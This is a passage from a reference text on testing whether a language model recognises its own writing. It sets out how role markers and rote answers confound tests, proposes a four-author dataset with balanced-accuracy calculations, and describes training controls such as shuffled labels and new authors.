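An assistant can use the role markers in a chat to tell which turns are its own. So even a large collection of chats in which it refers correctly to what it wrote earlier wouldn't show that it recognises its own writing.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 messages from such chats, 500 have the assistant marker and 500 have the user marker. The model wrote 490 of the assistant messages, and another model or a person wrote the other 10. People wrote 495 of the user messages, and the other 5 are the model's own text that a user pasted in. If the model ignored the wording and used only the markers, labelling every assistant message "mine" and every user message "not mine", it would correctly identify 490 of its 495 texts and reject 495 of the other 505, for a balanced accuracy of 98.5%.

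A model can also learn stock phrases by rote. "I have no memory of earlier conversations" is often true, but a model trained on many replies containing it would learn to say it whether or not it wrote the text in question. Rote claims of authorship are equally uninformative. In the ten-author test by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only when the text was its own. A transcript of it correctly claiming its own essay would look convincing to anyone who hadn't seen its other answers.

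A model that has learned to deny an ability can still show it when asked a different question. In *Latent Introspection*, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was close to chance at detecting injected concepts when the question described the injection and the prompt included no extra document. When the question only asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy rose to 68%, and it reached 84% with meaningless filler text added. Testers should therefore ask about authorship in several ways, and compare the probability the model assigns to "yes" across texts as well as its answers.

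Transcripts and web text also contain a lot of writing by other models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this, or training on other models' outputs, may be why models attributed so many texts to GPT and Claude. They couldn't test the idea, and they note that it isn't clear why learning from GPT's text would make a model name GPT as the author. If a developer trains a model on another model's replies and puts them in the assistant's message, the data labels those replies as the assistant's own.

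### A dataset that separates the explanations

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It combines controls that earlier experiments mostly used separately.

Call the model under test A and another chat model B. For each of several thousand requests, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty", the tester collects four replies:

- A's own reply, in its default character and at an ordinary temperature.
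- B's reply to the same request.
- B's paraphrase of A's reply, which keeps the content and changes the wording.
- A reply by a person.

The author is whoever chose the words, so only A's own reply is labelled "mine". It also matters whether the model wrote in its default character, because Llama 3.1 70B failed to recognise most of what it had written as a pirate. Temperature matters too. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* found that the same model's confidence that it had written its own summaries fell sharply when they were generated at a temperature of 2.5 or more.

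Each reply then appears twice, once in an assistant message after the request and once in a user message that quotes the request and the reply. The tester asks whether A wrote the reply. Every request therefore produces eight examples, and the marker does not predict the right answer.

Suppose A ignores the text and says "yes" with probability $u$ after an assistant marker and $v$ after a user marker. It then claims a share $(u+v)/2$ of its own replies and the same share of everyone else's, so its balanced accuracy is

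$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{u+v}{2}+\left(1-\frac{u+v}{2}\right)\right]=\frac{1}{2}$$

The model that scored 98.5% on the chat logs has $u=1$ and $v=0$, and here it scores 50%.

A score above 50% can still have several explanations, so the dataset includes three kinds of text by others. The table shows how often A would answer "yes" to each kind, averaged over both markers, if it relied on a single cue.

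| Cue | A's reply | B's reply | B's paraphrase of A | Human reply | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role marker | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| None (always "no") | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Whether an AI wrote it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Whether A would make these points | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| A's wording | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A model that can only distinguish AI from human writing would score 67%, which could easily be mistaken for partial self-recognition. Testers should therefore report the rate for each kind of text as well as the total. With 500 test requests, each rate would vary by only about two percentage points by chance, so the separate rates would make these patterns easy to tell apart.

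The paraphrase needs a further check, because A might detect that a text is a paraphrase without recognising whose wording it is. Ardoin and colleagues had a related problem with their watermark detector, which did slightly worse when they paraphrased the human texts as well as the AI ones, because paraphrasing made human text look more like AI text. Adding A's paraphrase of B's reply, labelled "mine", would deal with this, since a model that rejected all paraphrases would get that example wrong.

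The tester should also control for the quality of the replies. In tests by St. Amand and colleagues, models scored nearly perfectly when the other author was a much weaker model and below chance when it was a stronger one. When models compared two texts, how often they preferred their own accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it. B should therefore be about as capable as A. The tester can also ask A to rate each reply in a separate conversation, then check whether A still recognises its own among replies it rated equally. All replies should be about the same length.

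Requests that A and B answer identically must be removed from the training data. If both answer "Paris." to a question about the capital of France, the same text appears with opposite labels, and A can't label both correctly because identical text puts it in the same state.

Finally, a tester should check whether A can sort texts by author even if it can't identify its own. Ackerman and Panickssery call this discriminability, as opposed to true self-recognition, and Li and colleagues' matching task would test for it here. If A can match replies by author but can't identify which are its own, it lacks the connection between the style and itself.

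### Controls for training

Testing A on the dataset before any training shows what it can already do, and testing it again after training on the labels shows what it can learn from them. All eight examples from one request have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise A could memorise that a reply was its own when it appeared in an assistant message, and repeat that answer when the same reply appears in a user message.

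**New authors and topics.** The test set should include models, human writers and topics that were missing from training. If model A can tell its own text from B's but not from a new model C's, it has learned to recognise B's writing rather than its own. The hardest test would use close relatives, such as A's base model or an earlier version of A. Llama 3.1 70B was about as likely to claim authorship of its base model's summaries as of its own.

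**Shuffled and swapped labels.** A second copy of A trains on the same texts with the label "mine" assigned at random. It shouldn't improve on new texts. If it does, something other than the labels is responsible, such as practice with the question. But when Tagade and colleagues trained models on random authorship labels, the models' self-recognition fell to chance, and those that had also been trained on harmful data became more harmful. Random labels might therefore make training on the true labels look better than it is, so the comparison also needs an untrained copy.

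A third copy learns to claim B's replies. St. Amand and colleagues include this kind of training, teaching GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text. If A learned to call B's replies "mine" as quickly as its own, and applied the label equally well on new topics, "mine" would only be a label for whichever texts the trainer chose. If A needed 50 examples to claim its own style and 500 to claim B's, it would have had some link to its own style before training. Comparing learning speed is fairer than comparing final scores, because with enough examples both copies might get nearly everything right.

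A second model trains on the same examples, with the question changed to "Did A write this?" Earlier tests of self-prediction used a similar comparison, and here too the best choice is a close relative of A. If the second model does as well as A, the labels were enough and A needed no special knowledge of itself. If A does better, it may be using its own tendencies to judge the text.

After A is fine-tuned, it should write new replies for the test. Its weights have changed and it may write differently, so the old replies are not quite its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that some of their training runs made the model's summaries worse. Tagade and colleagues generated new summaries with whichever version of the model they were about to train, so the labels were correct at the start of training.

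If the old and new replies are almost the same, this won't reveal much. A stronger test would change how A writes, as the test for memorised self-descriptions does. After the authorship training, the tester trains A to use short sentences and no lists, with examples that never mention who wrote anything. A then judges its old and new replies, and the tester checks which style it labels as its own.

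A tester could also train a simple classifier on A's internal activations, using the same labels, to show whether A lacks the information or has it but fails to report it. Such classifiers can separate authors almost perfectly even when the model's own answers are poor.

| Result on new requests | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| 50% overall, with many more claims after the assistant marker | A reads the role marker |
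| 50% overall, with the same answer to nearly everything | A has learned to deny or claim authorship by rote |
| About 67%, with only human replies rejected | A recognises AI writing |
| High against B, near 50% against new authors | A has learned B's style |
| The copy with shuffled labels improves as much | The labels did not cause the improvement |
| A learns to claim B's replies as easily as its own | "Mine" is a label for any group of texts |
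| A close relative learns to identify A's replies equally well | The labels are enough, without special self-knowledge |
| The classifier succeeds and A's answers don't | A's activations contain evidence that it doesn't report |
| A still claims its old style after its writing has changed | A has memorised a description of an earlier author |
| High before training, including against close relatives and at equal quality | A already recognises its own style |
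| High after training, better than a close relative, and claims follow the new style | A judges authorship by how it would write now |
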